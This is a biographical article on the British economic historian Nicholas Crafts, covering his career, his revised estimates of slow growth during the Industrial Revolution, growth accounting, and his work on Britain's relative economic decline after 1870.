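# Nicholas Crafts (1949–2023), economic historian of British growth

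## Education and first posts, 1967–1977, with an outline of the whole career

Nicholas Crafts (9 March 1949 – 6 October 2023) was a British economic historian who spent half a century studying how fast economies had grown and why some grew faster than others. His best-known finding is that the British economy grew more slowly during the Industrial Revolution (usually dated from about 1760 to 1830) than the standard estimates had implied. He also worked on Britain's relative decline, in which the country became richer but grew more slowly than comparable countries, and on how long new technologies take to raise productivity.

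Economic historians still use Crafts's work, often as the starting point for new accounts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), which explains that year's Nobel prize in economics for Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, cites Crafts's 1985 book and a 1992 article by Crafts and Knick Harley for the view that British growth speeded up only gradually. Some historians had concluded from the slow growth that there was hardly a revolution left to explain, and the paper presents Mokyr's research on science and technology as a way past this difficulty. In *Nick Crafts's "Forging Ahead, Falling Behind & Fighting Back"*, Brad DeLong (2026) called Crafts "the indispensable guide" to British growth from the late eighteenth century to the financial crisis of 2008, because he had replaced clichés about Britain's rise and decline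 with an account that used numbers and economic theory.

The dates below for Crafts's posts and honours are his own, from his University of Warwick *Curriculum Vitae* of November 2021, except for the last two end dates and the second presidency, which come from the obituaries.

| Years | Post or honour |
|---|---|
| 1971–72 | Lecturer in economic history, Exeter |
| 1972–77 | Lecturer in economics, Warwick |
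| 1974–76 | Visiting assistant professor, University of California, Berkeley (on leave from Warwick) |
| 1977–86 | Lecturer in economics, Oxford, and fellow of University College |
| 1982–83 | Visiting professor, Stanford (on leave from Oxford) |
| 1987–88 | Professor of economic history, Leeds |
| 1988–95 | Professor of economic history, Warwick |
| 1992 | Fellow of the British Academy |
| 1995–2005 | Professor of economic history, London School of Economics (LSE) |
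| 2004–07 | President, Economic History Society |
| 2006–19 | Professor of economic history, Warwick; from 2010 also director of the CAGE research centre |
| 2014 | CBE, a state honour |
| 2019–23 | Professor of economic history, Sussex (part-time) |
| 2022–23 | President, Royal Economic Society |

Some tributes, including the one by four colleagues in the Economic History Society's *A tribute* (2023), date the Leeds chair to 1989–95. The CV contradicts this, as does Terence Mills, then a lecturer at Leeds, who recalls in the CAGE Research Centre's *A tribute to Nick Crafts (1949-2023)* (2024) that Crafts arrived in 1987.

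### From Cambridge to Berkeley

Crafts went from a grammar school in Mansfield to Trinity College, Cambridge, in 1967 to read economics. He took first-class honours in both parts of the Tripos, Cambridge's degree examinations, and won the Wrenbury Scholarship for the best economics degree of 1970. According to the University of Cambridge obituary, he "was always very confident in taking on senior academics he disagreed with". After one year of graduate study he became a lecturer at Exeter, and a year later he moved to the economics department at Warwick. He apparently never took a doctorate, since his CV lists only an honorary one, from Madrid in 2020. It was common enough in British economics at the time not to have one.

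His first article, in the *Economic Journal* of September 1973, challenged a senior academic, the American economist Irving Kravis, who had argued that foreign trade was a "handmaiden" of growth in the nineteenth century and not its engine. In Kravis's view, countries grew because of their land, their people and the way they organised their economies, and trade helped the process along. This is hard to test because exports and output tend to rise together whether foreign demand pulls an economy forward or a country becomes more productive for reasons of its own and so sells more abroad. To choose between the two explanations, one has to work out which came first and what would have happened to growth if trade had been smaller. *Trade as a handmaiden of growth* (Crafts and Kravis, 1973) took up fifteen pages, ten by Crafts and five of reply from Kravis. The exchange did not end the argument,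 and more than forty years later the economics blog Conversable Economist (2017) was still recommending Crafts's article as the place to begin on the historical side of it.

In 1974 Crafts took leave from Warwick and spent two years at Berkeley. There he saw first-hand what its practitioners called the cliometrics revolution in American economic history, which was by then well under way.

### What cliometrics changed

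Cliometrics, named after Clio, the Greek muse of history, is economic history done with economic theory, statistics and explicit numerical estimates. Historians had long used figures, but cliometrics mainly changed the order of work and how much of it a critic could check. A cliometrician tends to begin with a hypothesis, often taken from economic theory, asks what the evidence would look like if it were true, and then looks for that evidence or constructs it.

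The standard example is Robert Fogel's study of American railways, published in 1964. Many historians had written that the railways were indispensable to American growth. Fogel pointed out that this claim implied a comparison with an America without railways, and that nobody had made that comparison. He estimated what it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by river, canal and wagon, subtracted the actual cost with railways, and got a difference worth a few per cent of national income. That is a large sum, but an economy growing at a normal pace makes it up in a couple of years.

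Many historians disliked this approach. The calculation leaves out effects that nobody can price, and it starts from economic theory's assumptions about how markets worked, which a historian might have wanted to test. These objections are fair, and critics raised versions of them throughout Crafts's career. But a critic of Fogel could identify exactly which number was wrong, such as the cost of wagon haulage, replace it with a better one, and see whether the conclusion still held. Verbal judgements are much harder to test this way. Crafts made his own name by reworking the standard figures for British growth, which he could do because Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had set out their estimates in enough detail for someone else to take them apart.

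Four colleagues, writing for the Economic History Society, count Crafts among the pioneers of cliometrics in Europe and mention the annual Quantitative Economic History Conference he set up in Britain. Cliometrics spread unevenly. Alfonso Herranz-Loncán, who came to the LSE from Spain in 1998 to write a thesis under Crafts, recalls in the CAGE Research Centre tribute that it had hardly any influence on economic history in Spanish universities, and that he discovered it in Crafts's classes.

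### The papers of the 1970s

Crafts wrote three papers with N. J. Ireland, in 1975 and 1976, on marriage, births and the growth of the English population. Historians knew that the population had started to rise quickly in the eighteenth century but disagreed about why. People might have married younger and had more children, or fewer of them might have died. Parish registers gave only patchy evidence. Crafts and Ireland used simulation, which involves specifying a population's age at marriage, chance of conceiving, death rates and so on, then calculating how many children result. Changing only the age at marriage shows how much extra growth earlier marriage could have produced. Such a simulation can show that a proposed cause is too weak to explain the growth, but it cannot establish that people did marry earlier.

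In two further papers, of 1977 and 1978, Crafts studied enclosure, the process by which Acts of Parliament turned open fields and common land into separate private farms. In the first, he examined what determined the pace of enclosure. In the second, he returned to an old argument that enclosure pushed the rural poor off the land and so provided the factories with workers. If so, parishes that enclosed should have lost people, or gained them more slowly, compared with similar parishes that did not enclose.

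Crafts's most provocative early paper, whose title ended with the question "Why Was England First?", appeared in the *Economic History Review* in 1977. Tim Leunig, a later co-author, describes it in the CAGE Research Centre tribute as Crafts's first internationally comparative article, and thinks it underpinned the 1985 book. Historians comparing England with France usually listed things that England had and France lacked, such as coal or secure property rights, and called them the causes. Crafts objected that invention is partly luck. If, to use invented numbers, France had a 60 per cent chance in 1740 of making the decisive breakthroughs in cotton spinning first and England had 40 per cent, England would still have come first two times out of five. Historians would then have searched the English record for the advantages that made this inevitable. England's coming first is a single observation,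 and on its own it is weak evidence that England had the better odds.

This argument is good against other people's explanations but a weaker basis for one's own, because a single case does not allow anyone to estimate the odds either. It also does not explain why the breakthroughs came in the eighteenth century, in whichever country. Crafts returned to the idea in a short note in 1978, but he was already working mostly on other questions. In 1976 he had published a re-examination of Deane and Cole's estimates for the eighteenth century, which began his work on how fast Britain had really grown.

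### Growth accounting

Much of that work, and of what Crafts wrote about later periods, depends on growth accounting, a method for dividing growth in labour productivity between its sources. Robert Solow gave the method its modern form in 1957. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. These measures can differ, because if everyone works longer hours, output per worker rises but output per hour may not. Labour productivity can rise because each worker has more capital to work with, in the form of machines, buildings or railways, which economists call capital deepening. It can also rise because the same workers produce more with the same capital.

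The starting point is an equation for output, $Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, in which $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is total factor productivity (TFP), the output obtained from each combined unit of labour and capital. Divide both sides by $L$, turn everything into growth rates, and the result is:

growth of output per worker = capital's income share × growth of capital per worker + TFP growth

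Capital's income share is the part of national income that owners of capital receive as profits, interest and rent. The formula includes it on the assumption that capital in competitive markets earns what it adds to output. If that holds, a share of 0.4 means that 1 per cent more capital, with the same number of workers, raises output by 0.4 per cent.

In an imaginary economy with a capital share of 0.4, capital per worker grows by 1.0 per cent a year and output per worker by 1.5 per cent. Capital deepening contributes 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4 percentage points of the growth in output per worker. TFP growth contributes the remaining 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 points, or nearly three-quarters.

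The 1.1 is what remains after subtracting the part of growth attributable to capital, so economists often call it the residual. Because it is calculated rather than observed, it includes every error in the other numbers. If capital per worker had really grown by 2.0 per cent, TFP growth would fall to 0.7; if the capital share were 0.3, it would rise to 1.2. Errors of this size are a nuisance with modern statistics, but they can decide an argument about the eighteenth century, which had no national accounts and for which historians have to estimate the capital stock from fragmentary evidence. Historical versions of the formula usually also include land, with its own income share, because acres per worker matter a good deal in a farming economy.

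TFP growth includes new techniques, but also better organisation, the movement of workers to more productive jobs, economies of scale and, unless the accountant allows for them separately, improvements in education. It therefore covers more than technological progress, though readers often treat the two as the same. Moses Abramovitz, another of the economists who developed the approach, called the residual a measure of our ignorance. TFP growth also misses some of what technology does. A mill owner who buys a steam engine adds to the capital stock, so the formula credits part of the extra cloth to capital deepening, even though the engine first had to be invented. The method shows how growth divides between inputs and the residual, but not what would have happened without one of them.

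Solow attributed about seven-eighths of the growth in US output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to the residual. Crafts's figure for Britain during the Industrial Revolution is far smaller in absolute terms. Mark Koyama, in the review that DeLong reposted, quotes TFP growth of 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1850. Over those eighty years, that compounds to nearly 40 per cent more output from the same labour and capital.

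## Measuring growth in the Industrial Revolution, from 1976

When Crafts began studying the eighteenth century, the standard figures came from Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962). Deane and Cole found that output grew clearly faster than population after about 1785, and that output per head then rose at more than three times its average rate for the rest of the century. An index of industrial production by the German economist Walther Hoffmann also rose steeply in those decades. Both seemed to fit what Walt Rostow had called a "take-off", a short burst after which growth sustained itself.

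Deane and Cole had few direct records of eighteenth-century output, so they used stand-ins. Harley explains in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History* that population supplied the main trend for farming and services, which made up nearly three-quarters of their index in 1700. For industries that traded abroad, they added the official values of imports and exports. The index therefore grows faster in the 1740s because population did, and again in the 1780s and 1790s because foreign trade did. Harley also points out that Deane and Cole's own study of textiles, in the same book, shows output growing by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while their index for manufacturing more than doubles. Textiles were supposed to be leading the growth, so it is hard to see how both figures could be right.

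### The corrections

Crafts began by questioning how Deane and Cole had estimated farm output. They had assumed that it followed population, apart from grain imports and exports, which implied that people ate the same amount whatever happened to prices and incomes. In *English Economic Growth in the Eighteenth Century*, Crafts (1976) objected that before 1740 food was getting cheaper while population hardly grew, and people who can afford more food usually buy more of it. He therefore estimated demand from incomes and food prices, and found that farming had grown faster before 1740 than Deane and Cole allowed, and more slowly later in the century, when food became more expensive. Because some of the growth had come earlier, the estimated acceleration was smaller.

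The estimates for services had a similar weakness, since there is no particular reason for service output to keep pace with population. Crafts then estimated the main branches separately.

The most important correction for the early nineteenth century concerned prices. Deane and Cole had national income for those years in pounds, and to get real output they adjusted it with an index of wholesale prices. That index fell much further after the Napoleonic Wars than prices in general, so using it overstated growth. Suppose, for illustration, that money income rises by 10 per cent over thirty years. Real output then rises by 57 per cent (1.5 per cent a year) if prices fall by 30 per cent, but by only 29 per cent (0.9 per cent a year) if they fall by 15 per cent.

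Knick Harley, working separately, challenged Hoffmann's industrial index. Hoffmann had records for some industries, including cotton, but nothing usable for many others, and he in effect assumed that the missing industries had grown at the same rate as the recorded ones. Suppose cotton is 10 per cent of industry and grows at 7 per cent a year, other recorded industries are 40 per cent and grow at 2 per cent, and unrecorded ones are 50 per cent and grow at 1 per cent. True industrial growth is 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.0 per cent, but the recorded half grows at 3.0 per cent. Applying that rate to all industry counts cotton as 20 per cent of the total instead of 10. Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, gave the industries more suitable weights and found that industrial growth had been about a third slower than existing estimates.

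Crafts (1985) brought the revisions together in a new set of national accounts in *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution*. These accounts put growth in output per head at 0.31 per cent a year in 1700–60, almost zero in 1760–80, 0.35 per cent in 1780–1801 and 0.52 per cent in 1801–31. Growth accelerated slightly, but not enough to infer from these figures alone that a revolution had started around 1785.

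The change is larger still for total factor productivity. Charles Feinstein had applied growth accounting to Deane and Cole's output figures in 1981. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, set Feinstein's results beside a version that uses the revised output:

| Estimate | Period | Output growth (% a year) | TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 1761–1800 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
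| | 1801–30 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| | 1831–60 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Crafts | 1760–80 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| | 1780–1831 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| | 1831–73 | 2.4 | 0.75 |

TFP growth is a residual, so lowering the estimate of output growth lowers it by nearly the same amount unless the estimates of capital and labour growth are also lowered, which nobody had done. Its exact size still depends on method. The 1985 book gave 0.7 per cent a year for 1801–31, while Crafts and Harley's *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992) gave 0.35. In *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution* (2000), Antràs and Voth traced much of that drop to the omission of land from the inputs in 1992. Land grew very slowly, so leaving it out gives more weight to inputs that grew fast. With land included, the 1992 figure becomes 0.5. The difference is large relative to the estimates, but all of them are well below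 1.3.

### A richer eighteenth century

The revisions hardly changed the estimates for the middle of the nineteenth century, when the sources are much better, so slower growth before then implies that output started from a higher level. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, calculated that on Crafts's growth rates, national output in 1760 must have been about 60 per cent larger than Deane and Cole supposed. Output per head rose by 29 per cent between 1760 and 1831 on Crafts's rates, compared with 87 per cent on theirs. Because growth before 1760 was slow too, output in 1700 must also have been higher than they supposed. Britain must therefore have got ahead of most of its neighbours earlier than historians had thought, and part of what they wanted to explain about the Industrial Revolution had happened before it began.

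In the Crafts-Harley view, employment did shift quickly out of agriculture. Around 1800 only about 40 per cent of working Englishmen were on the land, compared with 65 to 80 per cent in most of continental Europe. Crafts compared countries at similar levels of income and found Britain far more urban and far less agricultural than the others. British farm workers also produced about as much, by value, as the average British worker, while those on the Continent produced much less than the average there.

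This helps explain how people could leave farming quickly without the whole economy growing quickly. Moving a worker from a field to a workshop raises national output only by the difference between what the worker produces in each. That difference is small where farming is nearly as productive as other work, and many of the new jobs were in building, domestic service or old-fashioned crafts, where output per worker was rising slowly if at all. Productive farming still mattered a great deal because it let a fairly constant number of farm workers feed a growing population. According to Wrigley, England probably had few if any more farm workers in 1800 than in 1600, although its population had more than doubled.

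Wrigley accepted Crafts's comparisons but doubted that they showed Britain to be so unusual. The Netherlands already had only about 40 per cent of its workforce in farming in the 1670s, and was richer than England for most of the two centuries before 1800. On this view, England was following the Dutch, and the continental countries in Crafts's comparison were lagging. The objection concerns the meaning of Britain's early lead and does not affect the growth rates.

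### The accounting for the modernised industries

Spinning machines, coke-fired ironworks and railways transformed the industries that used them, yet the British economy as a whole grew slowly. In a 2002 paper, published in revised form in 2004, Crafts explained this largely by the fact that those industries were small relative to the whole economy. He measured how much the six industries that Harley had classed as modernised (cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways) contributed to economy-wide growth in labour productivity between 1780 and 1860. Labour productivity grew by 0.78 per cent a year, and these industries contributed 0.46 percentage points of that.

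Of the six industries' 0.46 points, 0.34 came from TFP growth within them and 0.12 from capital deepening. Their capital stock rose from £36 million to £458 million at constant prices, with railways accounting for £253 million of the final total. It grew by 3.2 per cent a year, about 2.0 points faster than the labour force. But the income from this capital was only 5.9 per cent of national income, so its contribution was 0.059 × 2.0, or 0.12 points. The rest of the economy, including farming, contributed the remaining 0.32 points.

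A few industries produced well over half of the productivity growth, but the total was still small because those industries were a modest part of the economy for most of the period. Crafts pointed out that labour productivity grew a little under 0.5 percentage points faster after 1780 than in 1700–80, which is about what the modernised industries contributed. On these figures, new technology can account for the whole acceleration.

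Crafts went further and credited technology with all TFP growth plus the capital deepening in the modernised industries, on the grounds that a new machine has to be built before anyone can benefit from the invention. On this basis, technology accounts for 0.68 of the 0.78 points, or 87 per cent. This is generous to technology, since investors would presumably have put some of that £253 million into something else if nobody had invented the railway. Crafts acknowledged that many economists would want an answer between this one and a calculation that credited technology with none of the capital deepening. Technology's share is only three-eighths when measured against growth in total output, which includes the effect of a fast-growing population.

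### Objections and replies

Many historians thought the national totals failed to capture what mattered. Julian Hoppit argued in 1990 that the weights given to different industries rested on flimsy evidence about how much value each one added. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson made a broader case in 1992. They thought the truly revolutionary changes were in regions, the organisation of work, population, and the labour of women and children. They also distrusted aggregate estimates in general and questioned the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling all inputs doubles output.

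Crafts and Harley replied in the same year with the restatement that gave their view its name. They accepted R. V. Jackson's correction to Crafts's figures for commerce and allowed that Jackson's industrial index, in which growth picks up as early as the 1780s, was a possible reading of the data, but they maintained that growth was slow. Part of the disagreement was over what to study, since Lancashire could be transformed while the national average rose slowly. But the objection would overturn the growth rates themselves only if the errors in them were large. In the invented example above, restoring the old total would require the unrecorded half of industry to grow at 3 per cent a year, three times its true rate. Weak evidence makes the estimates uncertain in both directions, so it does not by itself favour faster growth.

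Javier Cuenca Esteban used customs records to argue that movements in cotton prices implied much faster growth in cotton output than Harley and Crafts had estimated, enough to raise the national figure noticeably. Harley and Crafts defended their series in *Cotton Textiles and Industrial Output Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (1995), and Antràs and Voth report that most scholars sided with them.

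In 1997, Peter Temin used trade records to test whether technical progress had been confined to cotton, iron and a few other industries. In the simplest theory of trade, which goes back to David Ricardo, a country exports the goods in which its productivity advantage is greatest and imports the rest. If progress had been confined to a few industries, Britain should have ended up importing most other manufactures. It went on exporting them, so Temin concluded that progress must have been widespread. His test has the advantage of not depending on guesses about output.

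Harley and Crafts answered in 2000 with a simulation, a set of equations describing how Britain and the rest of the world produced, consumed and traded. They fitted it to 1841, then put in the smaller population and older techniques of 1770 to see how trade would differ. In their model, a growing population needed more food than British land could supply at a reasonable cost, so Britain had to import some. Cotton exports could not pay for all the imports, because the price of cotton goods fell as sales rose. Older industries therefore kept exporting without improving their techniques, and could do so because foreigners did not regard their own countries' goods as close substitutes.

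In an early version of the simulation, exports of miscellaneous older manufactures grew 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841, close to the actual 2.1-fold. When Harley and Crafts removed the pressure on farmland, these exports grew only 1.2-fold, so that pressure accounted for much of the simulated growth. Other results fitted badly. Exports of metal goods grew 31-fold in the simulation but only about 4.5-fold in fact, and simulated food imports grew more than twice as much as actual imports. The simulation is enough to show that Temin's conclusion does not follow from the trade pattern alone, but it is weaker evidence that progress really was narrow.

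David Greasley and Les Oxley started from endogenous growth theory, in which an economy can sustain growth through its own investment, including investment in education. They replaced ordinary labour with human capital, meaning the skills and schooling of the workforce, and gave it the same weight of 0.6. This produced TFP growth of 0.1, 0.0 and −0.2 per cent a year for the three periods in which Crafts had 0.0, 0.3 and 0.75. If they were right, growth came almost entirely from accumulation rather than invention. Crafts answered that their formula had no empirical justification and, citing calculations by David Mitch, that it implied an astonishing return on very small increases in schooling. This reply seems decisive. Greasley and Oxley's inputs were probably wrong, since their calculation leaves no role for new techniques between 1831 and 1873, when railways were spreading across the country.

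Joel Mokyr accepted slow aggregate growth more readily, but thought historians should not infer from it that invention was confined to a few industries. He saw inventiveness across a wide range of trades, much of it in improvements that spread slowly or that output statistics could not measure, and he warned against expecting breakthroughs to raise productivity at once. Crafts agreed that the gains took time. The accounts show little TFP growth beyond the contributions of the modernised industries and farming, so inventions elsewhere cannot have cut costs very much before 1860. Those inventions could still have been numerous, and they could have improved the quality of goods, which the accounts would largely miss.

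### A check from wages, rents and interest

Nearly all of these arguments drew on the same scarce records of output. Antràs and Voth avoided those records by measuring productivity from prices. If an economy gets more output from the same land, labour and capital, the extra becomes someone's income, so wages, rents and the return on capital must on average rise faster than the prices of goods. Their average rise relative to goods prices, weighted by each one's share of national income, equals TFP growth.

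For 1801–31 they estimated that the real cost of using capital rose by 0.83 per cent a year, real wages by 0.34 and real land rents by 0.20. Weighted by 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15, these rates give 0.49 per cent a year. The Crafts-Harley figure, calculated with the same three inputs, is 0.50. For 1770–1801 the price method gave 0.12, compared with 0.19 from the output figures for 1760–1801.

The match is slightly weaker than it looks. When Antràs and Voth measured the return on capital from charities' investments instead of government bonds, TFP growth in 1801–31 rose to 1.05 per cent a year. With wholesale prices instead of consumer prices, it reached 1.66 per cent, higher than Feinstein's figure. The choice of price index, which Crafts had criticised in Deane and Cole, can therefore undo the result here too. But the same alternatives make TFP fall in 1770–1801, by 0.31 and 0.70 per cent a year.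 Averaged over 1770–1831, they give growth of about 0.4 and 0.5 per cent a year, compared with 0.3 for the preferred version. The finding that growth was slow over the six decades therefore holds up well, although the timing of that growth depends on the data used.

### Later estimates

In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors published a new series for output from 1270 to 1870, built up industry by industry. It broadly confirmed the Crafts-Harley picture, and put growth in the first three decades of the nineteenth century slightly below even their estimate. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019; journal version 2021), Crafts redid the growth accounts with this series, better estimates of capital, and hours worked instead of the number of workers. He found that TFP grew by 0.05 per cent a year in 1760–80, 0.27 in 1780–1800, 0.19 in 1800–30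 and 0.46 in 1830–56. It did not reach 1.34 per cent, about the rate that Feinstein had found for 1801–30, until 1856–73.

Estimates of hours worked are the weakest part of the new accounts. Crafts thought all of them unreliable, and noted that output per hour would fall between 1760 and 1800 under a rival series by Hans-Joachim Voth, in which people worked much longer hours by 1800. In a separate survey, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), Crafts again found a gradual acceleration and no take-off.

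The original view needed more revision on industrial employment. Research on occupations showed that many more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than Crafts had assumed in the 1980s. The industrial workforce must therefore have grown less afterwards, so higher productivity accounts for more of the growth in industrial output. In a 2014 working paper, *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts accepted that industrial labour productivity had grown faster than was believed in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. The research on occupations also means that some of the movement into industry, which Crafts and Harley had treated as the revolutionary part of the period, took place before 1760.

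In the newest work, *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870, mainly from wages and population. When the Black Death killed much of the population, labour became scarce and wages rose; they fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 wages and population were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not changed. After that, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between the two would predict. The three economists estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

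The last figure is about 0.5 per cent a year, close to what Crafts had found by other means. The estimate depends on how one treats land. Bouscasse and colleagues allowed land to become less important to production after 1760, as coal replaced firewood and animals as a source of energy, and they counted the resulting growth as structural change. When they held the importance of land constant, they estimated productivity growth after 1800 at 16 per cent a decade, or about 1.5 per cent a year, which is faster than Feinstein's estimate that Crafts had set out to correct. They note that one could reasonably call the shift away from land a productivity gain too.

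## Britain's relative decline and economic policy: Warwick and LSE, 1988–2019

After the 1985 book, Crafts turned increasingly to the period after 1870, when countries that had industrialised later than Britain caught up and then overtook it. In 2002 the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank, published his short book on the subject. According to the IEA's summary of the book, *Government Must Continue to Reject Previous Labour Policies*, Britain's real output per person had grown almost sixfold since 1870, but the country had slipped from second to seventeenth place in the world.

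Countries that start behind can copy existing techniques and move people out of unproductive farming, so they tend to grow faster for a while. Crafts was therefore not surprised that other countries caught up with Britain, but he thought that their overtaking it needed an explanation. *Forging Ahead, Falling Behind and Fighting Back* (2018) summed up three decades of his work on the question. The figures below come from his *British Relative Economic Decline Revisited* (2011), which became a journal article in 2012.

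| Year | British output per person as % of US | As % of German | As % of French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 131 | 174 | 170 |
| 1913 | 93 | 135 | 141 |
| 1929 | 80 | 136 | 117 |
| 1950 | 73 | 162 | 134 |
| 1979 | 70 | 86 | 90 |
| 2007 | 75 | 101 | 106 |

The German column refers to West Germany from 1950. Britain lost most of its ground against the United States before 1950, and against France and Germany between 1950 and 1979.

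### Before 1914

In 1970 the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey argued that late Victorian Britain had grown about as fast as its resources and the available technology allowed. Crafts disagreed at first, in a 1979 article, "Victorian Britain Did Fail", but later accepted most of McCloskey's case, which better productivity estimates supported. Around 1910, total factor productivity in the US economy as a whole was still about 10 per cent below the British level, and in Germany it was 25 per cent below. American industry was about 50 per cent ahead of British industry, but it had been just as far ahead in 1870. Crafts attributed the American lead to cheap natural resources and a huge home market, which British firms could not have copied. In *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification* (2020), Crafts described Germany's growth up to 1913 as successful catching-up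 that still left a significant productivity gap.

In McCloskey's account, competition kept managers efficient, because those who ignored a cheaper technique lost business to those who adopted it. Crafts, Tim Leunig and Abay Mulatu tested this on the railways, which faced little competition. They compared the costs of 14 large railway companies with the lowest costs at which each could have run the same services. In 1900 the median company's costs were 10.2 per cent too high, a waste equal to about 1 per cent of national output. The companies had thousands of small shareholders, none with enough votes to discipline the managers. When regulation and rising costs squeezed profits after 1900, the managers found savings, and by 1910 the median excess had fallen to 2.6 per cent.

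Crafts did not completely clear the Victorians and Edwardians of blame for Britain's relative decline. British TFP grew by only 0.3 per cent a year between 1891 and 1929, compared with 1.0 per cent in the United States and 0.9 per cent in Germany. He thought that weak education and technology policies might explain some of the gap with the United States.

### Protection and cartels between the wars

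Faced with falling prices and mass unemployment, British governments in the 1930s tried to restore profits by raising prices relative to wages. They imposed a general tariff on manufactures in 1932 and encouraged firms in the same industry to agree on prices or output instead of competing. By 1935 these cartels covered at least 29 per cent of manufacturing output. Between 1924 and 1935 the share of value added left after wages rose by 3.8 percentage points across manufacturing and by 9.0 points in the cartelised industries.

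Crafts and his former doctoral student Stephen Broadberry examined the consequences in a 1992 article, "Britain's Productivity Gap in the 1930s". In 1937 American manufacturing produced 2.7 times as much per hour as British manufacturing, up from 2.4 times in 1913. Broadberry and Crafts thought that earlier explanations had neglected workers' skills and the retreat from competition. They found that productivity did worse between 1924 and 1935 in British industries where profit margins rose more. They also found that British industries were further behind their American counterparts where the three largest British firms held a larger share of the market. Case studies of individual industries supported these findings.

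These are correlations, and poor performance may have led to some of the cartels. The government sponsored cartels in coal and cotton because those industries were already in trouble. The evidence is stronger against the claim, common at the time, that cartels would help industries to modernise, because they did little to raise productivity in coal, cotton and steel.

The effect of the tariff is harder to judge. Michael Kitson and Solomos Solomou had found that productivity growth rose by 2.28 percentage points in the newly protected industries in the early 1930s, and hardly at all in the others. Crafts extended the comparison to 1948 and separated industries that had received tariffs in the 1920s from those that received high ones in 1932. The 1932 group had no lasting advantage over industries with little or no protection. Productivity growth in the 1920s group slowed by 1.8 percentage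 points more than in those industries. Long protection seems to have done harm, although the later period includes the Second World War, which affected some industries very differently from others.

### The postwar bargain

Between 1950 and 1973 the British economy grew faster than ever before, but output per person rose by only 2.4 per cent a year, compared with 4.0 per cent in France and 5.0 per cent in West Germany. By 1973, seven European countries had higher output per person than Britain. Crafts had studied these comparisons through a research network on postwar growth, which he and Gianni Toniolo directed in 1992–93 with money from the European Commission.

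Poorer economies had more room to catch up, so the raw gap in growth exaggerates Britain's failure. Crafts and Toniolo allowed for this by comparing European regions according to their income in 1950. British regions grew about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than Dutch regions that had started at the same level. By 1973 this had left British income almost 20 per cent below its potential. Slower growth of capital per worker and slower TFP growth contributed about equally to Britain's productivity shortfall against West Germany. A widening skills gap also contributed. Between 1950 and the late 1970s, the share of the workforce with at least intermediate qualifications rose from 15 to 65 per cent in West Germany, but only from 12 to 29 per cent in Britain.

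Broadberry and Crafts explained much of the failure by an arrangement that suited managers, unions and ministers. In a hypothetical case, a firm with no serious rivals could make a product for £90 and sell it for £110. The £20 could go to shareholders as profit or to workers as higher pay. But if the managers did not look hard for savings and the union insisted on larger crews than the work needed, the product might cost £105 to make, and the firm would still be profitable. If a rival began selling the same product for £95, the firm would have to cut its costs or close.

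Britain had the conditions for this in the 1950s. Only 27 per cent of manufacturing was free of price-fixing, judging by the agreements that firms had to register under a 1956 law. Tariffs on manufactures, at 14.5 per cent in 1960, were about as high as in 1935. Family owners were giving way to scattered shareholders, who could not easily control managers, and takeovers did not discipline managers effectively either. Several unions, each representing a different craft, often bargained in the same factory. Once a firm had bought a machine, a union could demand a share of the returns in exchange for letting its members use it, which could discourage investment.

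West German unions and employers negotiated on a large enough scale that workers could accept modest pay rises and expect firms to invest the extra profits. A British craft union that held back its pay claim had no assurance that other unions would do the same. Crafts (2017), in *The Postwar British Productivity Failure*, called the failure "avoidable but understandable". He traced craft unions to Britain's early industrialisation and thought that the country could not simply have adopted German institutions.

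Governments protected the arrangement partly because they feared unemployment. One study found that a governing party had no chance of leading in the polls once more than 400,000 people, or about 1.8 per cent of the workforce, were out of work. Keeping unemployment that low without inflation required union leaders to restrain wage claims, so ministers avoided reforms that the unions opposed. They also subsidised struggling firms. By 1974 the state had spent £1.5 billion on civil aircraft and got back £0.14 billion.

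Economic theory does not guarantee that competition will help. A monopolist has a reason to invent because it can keep the profits, while a firm in a crowded market may see rivals copy its invention. Crafts therefore relied on evidence from British firms. David Metcalf found that union bargaining lowered productivity in industries with little competition and had no effect elsewhere, as Crafts's explanation implies. George Symeonidis studied the effects of the 1956 law that broke up many cartels. Between 1954–63 and 1964–73, annual labour productivity growth in industries that had colluded rose by 1.8 percentage points relative to other industries. This is stronger evidence than the correlations for the 1930s, because the law led many industries to abandon collusion for reasons largely unrelated to their own productivity.

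### Critics and replies

The historian Jim Tomlinson argued in 1996 that "decline" was an ideological construct, bound up with political fights over economic policy. Crafts conceded the point but thought the income shortfall large enough to worry about, whatever it was called. In the journal *Business History*, Tomlinson and Nick Tiratsoo then criticised Broadberry and Crafts's account of the postwar settlement. In their own studies of the 1945–51 Labour government, they had described ministers pushing industry to become more efficient and employers resisting. If so, a bargain between the government and the unions cannot be mainly to blame. Broadberry and Crafts replied in 1998 in an article subtitled "Not Such a Good Bargain after All".

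Some of Crafts's own evidence supports the emphasis on employers. He often cited a review of 25 industrial case studies, 23 of which reported inefficient use of labour. Poor management was a cause in 21 of them and restrictive practices by workers in 14. Crafts's explanation needs both causes, but its critics had reason to object when people read it mainly as a case against the unions.

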